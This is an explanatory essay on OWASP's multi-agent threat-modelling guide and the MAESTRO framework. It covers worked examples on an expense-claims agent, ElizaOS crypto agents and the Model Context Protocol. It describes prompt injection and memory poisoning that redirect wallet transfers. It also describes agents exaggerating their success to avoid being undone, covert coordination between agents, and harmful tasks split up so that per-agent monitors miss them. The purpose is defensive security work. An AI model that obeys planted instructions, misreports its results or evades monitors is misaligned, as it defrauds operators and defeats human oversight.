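# OWASP's Multi-Agentic System Threat Modelling Guide

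## What is the guide, and how does its method work?

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) explains how to find security threats in software made up of several AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer-driven foundation for software security, and its Agentic Security Initiative produced the guide. OWASP's website dates the guide 23 April 2025. Agentic Threat Modeling's *License* gives 22 April; it is part of a playbook in which a community project restated and expanded the guide in February 2026. The reference list of *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a paper with its own threat list, credits the guide to five authors, including Ken Huang and John Sotiropoulos. Huang devised the framework the guide is based on. Sotiropoulos co-leads the initiative, according to his slides (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

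An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and to act through tools, such as a web browser, a database query or a payment service, with some independence from a human operator. A multi-agent system is several agents that coordinate to reach shared or distributed goals. For instance, one agent might plan software releases while a second monitors performance and a third undoes a release that goes wrong. A threat model is a structured account of what a system contains, what could go wrong with it and what to do about that. Engineers usually write one while designing the system and revise it as the system changes.

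### The list of threats

The guide applies a list of agentic threats that OWASP first released in February 2025. The original list has fifteen entries, numbered T1 to T15. Its current edition, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), is intended for "builders and defenders of agentic applications", meaning developers, architects, test engineers and security staff.

Ten of the fifteen threats can affect a single agent with no human reviewer or user involved. They are memory poisoning (T1), tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), cascading hallucination (T5), manipulation of the agent's goals (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), untraceable actions (T8), identity spoofing (T9) and unexpected code execution (T11). Two more involve people, because attackers can overwhelm the humans who are supposed to approve an agent's decisions (T10) or use an agent to manipulate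 a user who trusts it (T15). The remaining three need more than one agent: poisoned communication between agents (T12), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on the way agents delegate work (T14).

Five of these come up constantly in the guide's method, and the short names hide a good deal.

Memory poisoning means planting false data in an agent's memory. In OWASP's example, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records chartered flights as free, and from then on it makes bookings without payment. The false data remains after the conversation ends, and if several agents share the memory, it also affects agents that the attacker never contacted.

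In tool misuse, the attacker tricks an agent into abusing a tool it is allowed to use. Ordinary access control does little to prevent this, because every call is authorized. For example, an agent might fetch confidential records through one permitted service and then paste them into a reply that the attacker can read.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model generates. It cascades when an agent stores it or passes it on, and later treats it as fact. In OWASP's example, one agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the error and act on it.

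Identity spoofing covers attackers who pose as a user or an agent. The current edition also includes theft of an agent's permanent credentials, which lets an attacker call the underlying services directly, bypassing the chat interface where most of the safety filters are. In agent communication poisoning, an attacker falsifies messages between agents. As defences, OWASP suggests authenticating each message cryptographically and requiring several agents to agree before any critical decision.

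OWASP left general software flaws off the list, along with most weaknesses in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or fetching relevant stored text and giving it to a model before it answers), because other OWASP lists already cover them. It also chose not to tie the list to any one threat modelling method because, it said, methods "can impose cognitive barriers" on newcomers. The list therefore covers what can go wrong with agents in general, and the guide of April 2025 provides a procedure for working out where each threat could arise in a particular system.

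Applying that procedure turns up threats beyond T15, which are numbered from T16 upwards. *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a restatement of the guide by the consultancy Elevate, lists T16 as inconsistent model output and T17 as stored data that has become outdated. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released what it called a minor update of the original list. In that update, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 is supply-chain compromise, so a security report that cites "T16" without naming the edition is ambiguous.

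### Where MAESTRO comes from

The procedure rests on a framework called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on 6 February 2025. He published it on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body separate from OWASP, where he co-chairs the working groups on AI safety. Several secondary accounts wrongly credit OWASP with inventing the framework. HackerNoobTips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, a summary of the guide, describes it as a product of the Agentic Security Initiative, and Elevate writes of the "OWASP MAESTRO framework". The confusion is understandable, since Huang also contributes to OWASP's projects and the guide brought his framework to OWASP's readers.

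Huang built MAESTRO on his earlier seven-layer description of an agentic system. The layers run from the AI model at the bottom to the outside world at the top. The table lists them in order, with one component and one threat that Huang identified for each.

| Layer | Example of a component | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A large language model | A hidden trigger inside the model sets off harmful behaviour |
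| 2. Data operations | A vector database, which stores text so that software can search it by meaning | An attacker slips malicious data into the material that the agent retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the agent's workflow and calls its tools | A software library that the framework depends on contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud container in which the agent runs | An attacker who breaks into one container moves on to other systems |
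| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring dashboards | False monitoring data hides an incident from the security team |
| 6. Security and compliance | An AI agent that screens for attacks | Poisoned data leads the screening agent to misjudge what is a threat |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | A registry where users look up available agents | An attacker inserts a listing for a malicious agent |

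Diagrams of MAESTRO draw layer 6 as a vertical bar beside a horizontal stack of the other six layers, because security controls have no single location. A vector database and a cloud container both need access rules, and a tool call needs a permission check when the agent makes it. In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, Shad Malloy, a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, compares this arrangement to defence in depth, the old practice of placing protection at every level of a system.

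The vertical layer is also the hardest to use consistently. Nearly all of Huang's threats for it concern AI agents that work as security tools, whereas the later playbook fills it with ordinary controls such as role-based permissions and password storage. Malloy places an agent with too many privileges in layer 6 at one point in his article and in layer 4 at another. This does little harm if the team finds the problem either way, but two teams that model the same system may well produce threat lists that do not match layer by layer.

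### The procedure, step by step

An analyst begins by listing every model, data store, tool, outside service and human approval screen in the system, and assigns each item to the layer where it mainly belongs. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* advises separately recording items that span several layers. The playbook also has the analyst mark trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as a company's own records and a supplier's website.

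The analyst then goes through the layers one at a time and considers which threats from the OWASP list, T1 to T15, could arise in each. A threat may appear in more than one layer. Tool misuse, for example, belongs chiefly to the agent framework, but its effects show up in the ecosystem layer, where the agent deals with outsiders. Any plausible threat that matches none of the fifteen becomes an extended threat.

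The analyst then considers how four properties of agents, which the guide calls the agentic factors, change each threat. These factors make existing threats more dangerous, harder to detect or more likely to spread, but they are "not threats themselves", according to Agentic Threat Modeling's *Agentic Risk Factors*. None of the six steps in Huang's original article is a separate review of these factors.

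Non-determinism is the tendency of a model to give different outputs for identical inputs. An attack may fail ten times in testing and succeed on the eleventh. Non-determinism also makes monitoring harder, because nobody can say precisely what normal behaviour looks like.

Autonomy means the agent acts without a human approving each step, so it can quickly repeat a mistake. HackerNoobTips gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that keeps submitting blockchain transactions, each of which costs money.

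Agent identity management covers each agent's credentials and permissions. The classic failure is the "confused deputy", in which an agent has wider permissions than the user it serves, and the user, or an attacker posing as one, gets the agent to use them. For example, a database agent that can run any query and never checks who is asking will fetch records that the requester has no right to see.

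The fourth factor is agent-to-agent communication. Attackers can intercept it, and errors can spread through it. Some channels are easy to miss, such as a database that two agents both read and write without ever messaging each other.

After examining each layer, the analyst looks for cross-layer threats, which arise from the interaction of two or more layers. An analyst who studies each layer only separately can miss them. In Huang's example, an attacker uses a flaw in a cloud container (layer 4) to reach a running agent and writes malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). That data then corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The container flaw alone might look like a routine repair, and an analyst can see how serious it is only by following the chain to its end.

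This last search is the least mechanical part of the method and depends heavily on how well the analyst knows the system. Seven layers give 21 pairs and far more longer chains, but Huang's instructions are only to analyse how the layers interact and consider how a weakness in one might affect others. The playbook narrows the task with a checklist of seven recurring patterns, such as a hallucination that leads, through retrieved data, to a misused tool. The checklist helps beginners, but it will tend to turn up chains that somebody has already thought of.

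For example, several customer-service agents might consult one vector database of refund policies. The database belongs to layer 2, and the matching threat is memory poisoning, since anyone who can write a false policy into the database changes what every agent reads. All four factors make this worse: searches may return the false policy only some of the time, the agents pay refunds without approval, a shared account hides who wrote the entry, and the error spreads from one agent to the next through the database. The cross-layer step then traces the false policy from the database to the payment tool in layer 3 and on to the fraudulent customers in layer 7.

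The remaining steps of Huang's method resemble those of any other threat modelling. The team rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences for the most serious, puts them in place and keeps monitoring, since the system will change. The guide demonstrates the method on an expense-claims agent, the agent framework ElizaOS and the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data.

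### Why not use STRIDE?

Security teams already had methods for this kind of work. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name comes from six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then checks each element for each type of threat.

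Huang argues that STRIDE is not enough for agents. It has no category for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to cause model errors. It also works poorly for software that makes its own decisions, and it does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

The complaint about missing categories is the weaker part of his case. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, and *Securing Agentic AI* assigns a STRIDE category to each of the nine agent threats it lists. For example, it classifies floods of trivial alerts that exhaust human reviewers as denial of service. The stronger objection is that STRIDE does not show analysts where to look. The word "tampering" does not lead an analyst to examine a vector database the way a list of layers does.

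Malloy argues more convincingly that STRIDE assumes components have fixed roles. An agent is a process, but it also stores data, passes data along and acts on its own. One part of the system can treat an agent as a trusted insider while another treats it as a potentially hostile outsider, so the analyst no longer knows which type of component to draw it as. Some failures also involve no attacker. Malloy imagines an agent that books the cheapest flight to San Jose but picks the wrong San Jose. OWASP's entry for misaligned behaviour (T7) covers harm that arises "without direct malicious input", which doesn't fit naturally into any of STRIDE's six categories.

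Malloy expects practitioners to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and he follows a flight-booking agent through three stages to show when each is useful. At first the agent only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. An ordinary program doing this would face much the same threats, so STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can also call outside vendors and enter the company's approval process, MAESTRO's layers help identify risks that a conventional analysis may miss, such as a vendor's reply with hidden instructions to skip the approval step. When the company deploys the agent widely, Malloy combines the two methods, because STRIDE-style diagrams show the people involved and the trust boundaries they cross. He adds that some organisations now begin by treating their own agents as possible insider threats.

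His travel agent is hypothetical, and he reports no trial in which teams used each method on the same system and compared their findings. He and Huang also disagree less than it seems, since Huang calls STRIDE "a good starting point" that needs additions, and OWASP describes MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE. For a single call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy, Agentic Threat Modeling's *Overview* calls MAESTRO "likely overkill".

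## What do the three worked examples show?

Two of the guide's three examples cover real technologies: ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade on blockchains, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. The third, the expense-claims agent, represents a common type of system. All the threats are constructed scenarios, not reports of incidents. *Case Studies*, the community playbook's chapter on the examples, calls them "plausible threat scenarios" based on real architectures and known attack patterns.

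### The expense-claims agent

An employee files a claim with a description and, usually, a receipt. The agent's language model reads both, looks up the relevant rules in a vector database of company policy, and calls a tool that approves or rejects the claim. In Elevate's restatement of the guide, the database also holds past claims as examples. The agent reaches the finance system through a service account, a login for software instead of a person. A human reviewer checks a sample of the agent's decisions.

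Because the model's output varies, the agent may treat identical claims differently. In the playbook's scenario, an employee submits one receipt twice, and the agent approves it once and flags it once. Anyone who notices this can resubmit a rejected claim until it passes. If the agent approves a bad claim one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is about 65%. An ordinary program can prevent this by detecting a repeated receipt and keeping the first decision until a person overrules it. OWASP also advises flagging suspicious cases in which a high-risk system first denies a request and later approves it.

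The agent can also apply rules that no longer exist. A vector database stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and somebody has to recompute the embeddings when the text changes. In Elevate's example, a company stops reimbursing alcohol but leaves the old embeddings in place, so the agent keeps approving claims for drinks. Whenever the company publishes a policy, it needs to add the new version to the database and delete the old one together.

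A dishonest employee can exploit the same search. The database returns whatever most resembles the wording of the claim, so the employee describes an extravagant meal as a "business development lunch". This matches earlier extravagant meals that the company approved by mistake, and the agent repeats those mistakes. Elevate also mentions oddly formatted dates that lead the agent to apply the policy from the wrong period. The company can keep unreviewed approvals out of the database and convert dates to one format before any search. A fixed limit on the price of a meal helps more, because the wording of a claim has no effect on it.

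Skipped validation comes from a flaw in the agent framework. If the framework lets steps run in any order, the agent may go straight from collecting data to approving the claim. The approval tool should refuse any claim that lacks a record of completed validation, because telling the model to validate first is a weak defence.

An attacker who has taken over the agent may then hide the fraud by deleting log entries. An empty log would alert the auditors, so the attacker deletes only the entries for the fraudulent approvals, leaving a log that looks complete. OWASP recommends cryptographic logs that nobody can alter. One common design puts a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next, so a missing entry breaks the sequence. Comparing the log with the bank's list of payments would also expose the gap.

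The playbook's other threats for this system would be familiar to any company. For example, a developer puts the service account's credentials in a code repository, or the policy engine applies a default spending limit instead of the employee's own.

### The $950 claim

In *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, the playbook also works through a chain of errors in this system, using invented figures. The company's real policy requires a receipt for any expense over $25. The model hallucinates a rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt and are approved automatically, and it cites a section number for the rule. The agent saves this text in its working memory, which feeds into the retrieval system. The database then holds the hallucinated rule alongside the genuine ones, with nothing to show where it came from.

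An employee then claims $950 without a receipt. The agent looks up the receipt requirements and retrieves the invented rule. Since $950 is less than $1,000, the claim appears to comply, so the agent approves it and triggers payment. The amount is 38 times the real $25 limit. No human sees the claim first, because the agent may approve claims of this size on its own. Elevate has the same invented rule, but the $950 claim and the $25 limit come from the playbook.

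Storing the rule makes the error more harmful because a single invented policy can affect every later claim that retrieves it. In the playbook's example, the model might give the correct policy 99 times and the invented one once. Without storage, about one claim in a hundred would go wrong. But over 100 lookups, the chance of at least one invention that could be stored and reused is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

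The chain depends on two conditions that the playbook covers only briefly. First, the system must write the model's output back to the store from which it retrieves policy. If the company indexes only documents that its staff have approved, the invented rule never gets in. Second, the rule must outlast the conversation in which the model invented it. The walkthrough treats working memory, the conversation and the vector database as almost interchangeable, but a rule that exists only in one conversation disappears when that conversation ends. Elevate omits the write-back step, so it is unclear how the invented rule got into the database.

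Second, the agent must follow the invented rule over the real $25 rule. Both are in the same database and equally relevant to the search, so the agent may well retrieve both. The walkthrough does not explain why the agent would choose the invented one.

A few lines of conventional code would still stop the payment by rejecting any claim over $25 that has no receipt. This check belongs in the approval tool, outside the model, where an invented policy cannot change it. It should take the amount from the claim form, since the model might misread it. The playbook makes the same general point, that preventive controls must not depend on whether a model complies.

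Such a check works only for rules that a program can express. Whether a dinner was a genuine business expense is a matter of judgement, so the company also has to protect the database the agent uses to make that judgement. OWASP recommends recording the source of every memory update, checking new information before storing it, and keeping earlier versions so that staff can restore them.

According to the playbook, no single-layer analysis would have found the complete chain. That is probably right, but an analyst who looked only at the agent framework could still ask whether the approval tool checks for receipts, and would arrive at the same fix. The cross-layer search also shows that a model can poison its own database, which a review limited to outside attackers would miss.

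### ElizaOS

ElizaOS agents can trade cryptocurrency without a person approving each trade. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the assets that ElizaOS bots manage at more than $25 million. An agent reads messages and market data from sources such as Discord, X and blockchains. A character file sets its persona, a memory system stores its past interactions, and plugins carry out actions such as transfers. The agent pays from a digital wallet, and anyone with the wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend its contents. ElizaOS lets plugins use private keys but keeps the keys away from the language model.

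This arrangement makes it hard for an attacker to talk the model into revealing a key, but it offers little protection against a malicious plugin. In the playbook's scenario, a plugin from an outside developer steals the agent's credentials, and the thief uses them to drain the wallet. Careless storage can have the same result. Developers who follow the setup instructions from Base, a blockchain network, put their wallet-service credentials in a local settings file, which other code on the machine may be able to read.

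Operators can review plugins before installing them. They can also move the key to a separate signing service that approves or refuses each transfer and never releases the key. Spending limits inside the agent don't stop a thief who has the key, because the thief can make transfers without the agent.

Some attacks do not need the key. Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and a wallet, then asked it in a reply on X to send them a small sum. It complied, first on a test network and then with real funds. Labelling outside text as untrusted stopped this simple attack, but such defences failed against false instructions planted in the agent's memory. ElizaOS shared that memory across platforms, so an attacker could plant text through Discord to redirect a transfer that another user requested on X.

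Unlike the guide's scenarios, this experiment used the real framework, and it supports the playbook's case for controls outside the model. But fine-tuning, or further training of the model, substantially reduced the success of attacks in the team's wider tests. ElizaOS documentation on Mintlify also lists services for approving actions and restricting tools, which operators can use to enforce controls outside the model.

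Even without an attacker, an agent can get caught in a loop of paid transactions if a bug keeps it from recognising that a transaction is complete. Each repeat may also carry out an unwanted trade. At one submission every five seconds and a fee of $2 each, the fees alone would come to $1,440 an hour. The playbook calls for a circuit breaker, a program that halts the agent once it reaches a set number of transactions or amount of spending.

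In the last ElizaOS scenario, several agents unintentionally crash the price of a token. Each might have a sensible rule to sell when the price drops sharply. When a drop triggers one agent, its sale pushes the price lower and triggers the next. The playbook calls this "emergent collusion", although the agents have no agreement and need not exchange messages. An operator can cap the total that its own agents sell within an hour, but it cannot control other people's agents. The cap therefore reduces the operator's contribution to a crash but does not prevent one.

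Prevention matters more here than in the expense example because blockchain transactions, as Patlan and colleagues point out, are irreversible. A company may be able to recover an improper expense from the employee, but an operator who detects a blockchain theft can usually only prevent the next one.

The playbook therefore recommends hard spending limits. If the signing service sends no more than $500 a day and the key stays safe, an attacker who manipulates the agent for three days can take at most $1,500, however much the wallet contains. The limit also restricts legitimate trading, and a ban on all outgoing transfers would defeat the purpose of a trading agent. Patlan and colleagues similarly say that many users would find it impractical to remove risky functions from plugins.

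### The Model Context Protocol

MCP has three parts, which the playbook describes in its *MCP Integration Guide for Agentic AI Threat Modeling*. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a coding assistant. It contains a separate client to maintain its connection to each server. The servers provide tools, data and ready-made prompts.

If a server does not verify who is calling, any program that can reach it can impersonate a client and use the server's tools with the server's permissions. The security company Wallarm drew on the guide for its *Comprehensive MCP Security Checklist*, which recommends digital certificates and proof that the caller holds the matching private key. Wallarm also advises monitoring for unusual behaviour, since an attacker may have stolen valid credentials.

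An attacker can impersonate a server too, for instance by editing the configuration file that specifies which server the host starts. The rogue server can then return false data or capture whatever the client sends. It can also mislead the model about its tools, because the model chooses a tool by reading a description the server supplies. For example, a tool labelled "read-only" might delete records. MCP's specification tells developers to treat such labels as untrusted unless the server is trustworthy.

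A company can guard against rogue servers by restricting who may edit the configuration file, keeping a registry of approved servers, and requiring client and server to authenticate each other. The specification also encourages hosts to show users each tool call and let them reject it. Users lose that protection if they switch on automatic approval for every tool.

Mismatched schemas cause errors even without an attacker. A schema defines the inputs that a tool accepts. Suppose it defines an amount only as a whole number, and a client sends 950, meaning dollars, to a server that interprets it as cents. The server then pays $9.50 instead of $950. The playbook calls for strict schema validation, but a validator would accept 950 in either unit. Wallarm's advice to state units of measurement addresses the ambiguity.

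Clients that share a server can interfere with one another if the server stores their data together. In the playbook's example, a server holds a threat model for several users, and one user's client could read or corrupt another's work. The server should store each client's data separately and check permissions on every request.

Other threats in this example include a server open to the whole network because nobody set up a firewall, and a model that retries a faulty database query until it overloads the server. Most of them have remedies that are standard for client-server software, such as authentication, isolation and request limits. The less familiar problem is the model's reliance on a server's own description of its tools.

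OWASP has since produced a separate MCP Top 10, and *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) proposes three tiers of defences for it. Threat numbers differ here too, with selective log deletion listed as T23 in the playbook and T22 in Wallarm's checklist.

### Are these multi-agent systems?

OWASP says the guide applies its list of threats to "real-world multi-agent systems". Of the three examples, only ElizaOS clearly fits that description. Patlan and colleagues report that it supports collaboration between agents, and Base calls it a multi-agent framework.

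The playbook labels the expense system a single agent. OWASP's *Agentic AI* largely agrees, since it assigns the same workflow to one agent that reads the claims, processes the documents and routes them for approval. Some of the threats it lists involve other agents, such as a logging agent that an attacker uses to erase records and a compromised human-resources agent that grants fraudulent pay rises. The company may therefore run several agents, but the threats in the playbook's version of the example need only one. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, another chapter of the playbook, confirms that the chain from hallucination to retrieval to tool misuse applies to an agent working alone.

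OWASP describes MCP as an interface between an agent and a tool, so MCP is not itself a system of agents. OWASP names a different protocol, Agent2Agent, as a standard for communication between agents. MCP can still be part of a multi-agent system. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies four attack surfaces. Three of them, the tool definitions, the communication channel and the server itself, exist even with a single agent. The fourth, the "composition surface", appears only when multiple servers, tools and agents interact.

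The playbook lists 17 numbered threats across the three examples. Only the price crash requires more than one agent, and those agents trade in the same market but don't need to coordinate. Interference between clients might count as a second case if the clients belong to different agents.

The selection is defensible because every agent in a larger system has the weaknesses of an agent working alone, and an analyst has to find those too. HackerNoobTips also lists communication with non-agent systems, such as databases, as a feature of multi-agent systems, which would bring MCP within the guide's scope. But an agent working alone also communicates with databases, so this feature does little to distinguish multi-agent systems from single agents.

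The examples therefore demonstrate the layer-by-layer method better than they demonstrate what changes when agents work together. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) criticises the guide for treating hallucinations as isolated events and neglecting their spread between agents. The expense chain supports this criticism, because the invented rule passes from the model to a database and back to the same agent. In a multi-agent version, one agent might interpret the policy, a second check that interpretation and a third pay the claim. The analyst would then have to ask why the second agent accepted a rule that appears in no company document, and whether the third could have checked it.

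## Which threats are specific to multi-agent systems, and what does the guide miss?

One way to tell whether a threat is specific to multi-agent systems is to imagine a single agent doing all the work. If the threat remains, extra agents may make it worse but do not create it. For example, false data in memory can mislead a single agent, though it can mislead many more when they share that memory. A forged message from one agent to another is specific to multi-agent systems because it requires at least two agents.

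OWASP makes a similar distinction. It treats most of its threats as risks that any agent faces and that grow with a system's "complexity and scale", and presents rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on delegation (T14) as additional risks of a multi-agent design. The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* makes this distinction less clear. It lists the confused deputy as an indicator of T14 and malicious email as an indicator of poisoned agent communication (T12), although both can affect an agent working alone.

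### How trouble spreads between agents

According to HackerNoobTips, the guide identifies several threats that arise when agents interact. HackerNoobTips gives each threat only a line, and small, invented examples make the mechanisms easier to see.

Cascading trust failure starts when an attacker takes over one agent. Suppose one agent reads invoices, a second approves them and a third pays them. An attacker who controls the first has it report that a fake invoice matches a purchase order. The second agent approves the invoice because of that report, and the third pays because the second approved. The playbook's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* describes this kind of chain, in which compromising each component makes it possible to compromise the next. HackerNoobTips uses the same term for a chain reaction in which agents lose trust in one another, which could stop the work. Signed messages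 do not prevent the fraud, because the compromised agent signs its false report with a genuine key. To catch the fraud, the approving agent would have to look up the purchase order itself.

System-wide bias amplification needs no attacker. If three agents screen, rank and shortlist job applicants, and each passes on 95 applicants from one group for every 100 equally qualified applicants from another, the ratio after three stages is about 86 to 100. This compounding is not specific to multi-agent systems, because a single agent applying the same three filters would produce the same result. Using several agents adds another problem when one treats another's score as independent evidence. If the ranking agent lowers its score because the screening agent gave a low one, the shortlisting agent receives two low scores that appear to confirm each other.

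*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, a study of simple multi-agent designs, starts from the hypothesis that structured workflows act as echo chambers and amplify minor random biases. Developers might instead expect a group of agents to dilute the biases of its members.

In resource starvation, an attacker uses the agents' requests to one another to exhaust the whole system. If every agent that receives a request asks four others for help, for three rounds, one request produces 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 more. OWASP's advice on resource overload (T4) includes a limit on requests per agent session, but this attack could stay under it because each agent makes only four. A single limit shared by the original request and all the requests that follow from it would stop the growth. Elevate describes another form, in which a rogue agent monopolises resources that other agents need.

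Data can leak between agents without any of them exceeding its permissions. For example, a hospital's records agent might send a patient's whole file to a scheduling agent that needs only a name and the appointment length. The scheduling agent saves the file in a log, and a third agent that can read the log quotes the diagnosis in a reply to an insurer. HackerNoobTips points out that separate systems may share an agent, which gives data a route from one system to the other. The simplest precaution is for the records agent to send only the fields the recipient needs.

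Permission bypass exploits differences between agents' authorisation rules. Suppose a human-resources agent answers any employee, and a payroll agent answers any request from the human-resources agent. An employee can then get a colleague's salary by asking the human-resources agent, which requests it from the payroll agent. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and different teams may have written them. The playbook's version of this threat, the confused deputy, needs only one agent.

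The payroll agent could instead check the permissions of the employee who made the request. The system then has to pass proof of that employee's identity along the chain, which carries its own risk. The playbook lists twelve "blindspot vectors" as threats poorly covered by both the original list and the extended threats. In one, login tokens pass through intermediary agents, which gain access nobody meant to give them. In another, a malicious agent sends false information through a protocol such as Agent2Agent, and the recipient stores it in memory.

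A company can impose one set of permission rules on its own agents, but not on a supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) therefore has separate chapters on agents governed by one organisation, agents under federated governance and agents in open environments. MAESTRO covers all three in a single layer, the agent ecosystem.

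### Where T16 to T47 come from

The extended threats are harder to look up than T1 to T15 because sources disagree about their numbers and about who assigned them. The playbook calls T16 to T47 "project-local identifiers" from its own analysis, but indirect evidence strongly suggests that the guide used these numbers first.

The blog ogwilliam summarised the guide before the playbook appeared and attributed several numbers between T17 and T30 to it, including T26 for unstable model behaviour. Wallarm's checklist, which describes the guide as "recently released", also uses T26 for this problem and has numbers as high as T47. T26 probably comes from the guide, since both summaries name it as their source and two separate summaries are unlikely to have chosen the same number by chance.

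The playbook, by contrast, reserves T26 and T27 for future threats. It correctly states that the extended threats are not part of OWASP's official list, but its *MCP Integration* page contradicts this by labelling T40 and T47 "ASI", the initials of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

Some threat numbers also differ between summaries of the guide. Elevate lists exposed service accounts as T22 and log tampering as T23, while Wallarm and ogwilliam list them as T21 and T22. Elevate and ogwilliam both list a failure to enforce changing policies as T24. One of the summaries may contain a mistake, or the guide may number these threats differently in different examples.

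OWASP added to the confusion in December 2025, when its new edition of the official list reused T16 and T17 for different threats. The new edition's chapter on the agentic threat model still says that OWASP added no new supply-chain threat because another of its lists covers the subject, but a table a few pages later includes one as T17. In February 2026, the playbook's version table still listed the original edition as current. Teams that exchange threat lists should write each threat's name beside its number.

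### What Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt would add

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed 17 further categories of threat. They gave each a description and a short scenario, and classed ten as "not covered" by OWASP and seven as "partially covered". They deliberately considered what could go wrong, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. They gave no rule for deciding between the two labels, and some of their judgements are too harsh on OWASP.

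Most of the guide's scenarios involve a planner that divides a goal into tasks, an executor that carries them out, and a verifier that checks the results.

Goal drift occurs when a goal changes as agents pass it along. Suppose a manager asks a planner agent to cut cloud costs by a fifth without affecting customers. The planner tells a second planner to cut costs by a fifth but leaves out the condition about customers, and an executor then shuts down servers that customers rely on. No attacker is involved, and the executor did what it was told. If each handoff preserves a condition 95% of the time, the chance that it survives five handoffs is about 77%.

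Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say the guide partially covers goal drift, which seems fair. OWASP's entry on goal manipulation (T6) assumes an attacker, and its entry on misaligned behaviour (T7) includes agents that misinterpret their goals. Neither includes a check that compares the last instruction in a chain with the first. Developers can reduce goal drift by sending the original request with every task.

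OWASP's Multi-Agentic System Threat Modelling Guide classes unsafe inheritance of permissions as not covered. This threat occurs when one agent delegates work to another and the second receives powers it does not need. For example, a verifier only needs to read a proposed payment and accept or reject it. If it inherits the executor's permissions, it can also make the payment, and the company loses the protection of having one agent pay and another check. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice would then need to deceive only the verifier.

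Here "not covered" is doubtful. OWASP's entry on privilege compromise (T3) mentions "dynamic role inheritance" and recommends preventing agents from delegating privileges to one another unless a predefined workflow allows it. That wording comes from the December 2025 edition, published after the paper. But Wallarm's checklist, based on the newly released guide, gives almost the same advice under T3, so OWASP had probably published it before August. The paper adds a useful case in which a verifier gains extra powers through a design mistake, whereas T3 focuses on attackers who exploit such mistakes.

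The hallucination gap concerns hallucinations that checks fail to catch. In the paper's scenario, an executor invents a software function and the verifier accepts it because of prior trust. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say OWASP partially covers this under tool misuse and memory poisoning, but argue that it treats hallucinations as isolated events. They do not mention T5, the entry on hallucinations that spread through an agent's memory or interactions, as ogwilliam's summary of the guide defines it.

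OWASP therefore covers the spread of hallucinations, and the paper's main contribution is to explain why a second agent may fail to stop it. Several of the paper's other categories give further reasons. The executor's confident tone may sway the verifier, or the executor may exaggerate its success to keep its work from being undone. A verifier may also approve everything because the system rewards completed tasks.

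The verifier may also share the executor's blind spots. Suppose an executor hallucinates in 5% of tasks and a verifier catches 90% of those errors, leaving 0.5% of tasks wrong. If the verifier catches only half because both agents run on the same model, 2.5% of tasks go wrong. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists this problem, which it calls "monoculture collapse", among its six failure modes for multi-agent systems. OWASP recommends a second validation before agents use generated information in critical decisions, but this is much more useful if it doesn't depend on a similar model. For example, running the executor's code would show at once that the function does not exist.

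Some of the 17 categories don't require multiple agents. An agent working alone can learn to score well on a test without doing the task, and a poorly designed benchmark can reward its mistakes. Another category, using AI-generated messages to manipulate open-source maintainers, is mainly an attack on humans.

The paper is more persuasive on attacks that are not visible in any single agent's behavior. An attacker can divide a harmful task among agents so that each part looks acceptable, and a monitor that watches one agent at a time will miss it. Agents might also develop private conventions and coordinate without human reviewers or filters detecting it. The paper lists this covert coordination as not covered. According to HackerNoobTips, the guide does warn of collusion, including unplanned collusion, but a warning alone does not show an analyst how to find a hidden channel.

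A monitor can disrupt hidden channels by paraphrasing the messages between agents, but this may also remove details that the recipient needs. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt count this loss of context as a threat in itself. In their example, a filter drops part of the context when it rewrites a database query, and the database returns wrong or sensitive data.

They propose several ways to test for such failures but report no experiments of their own. One is chaos engineering, in which testers delay or corrupt messages to see whether the system recovers. Another is NetSafe, a framework for planting harmful content in chosen agents and measuring how far it spreads through differently connected networks. In a simpler test, one agent proposes an unsafe action and testers check whether a second objects. They also suggest letting agents interact for long periods in a closed environment while analysts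 watch for unexpected behaviour. The paper describes the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is based on a video game, as a card game, so readers who want to use these tests should consult the original sources.

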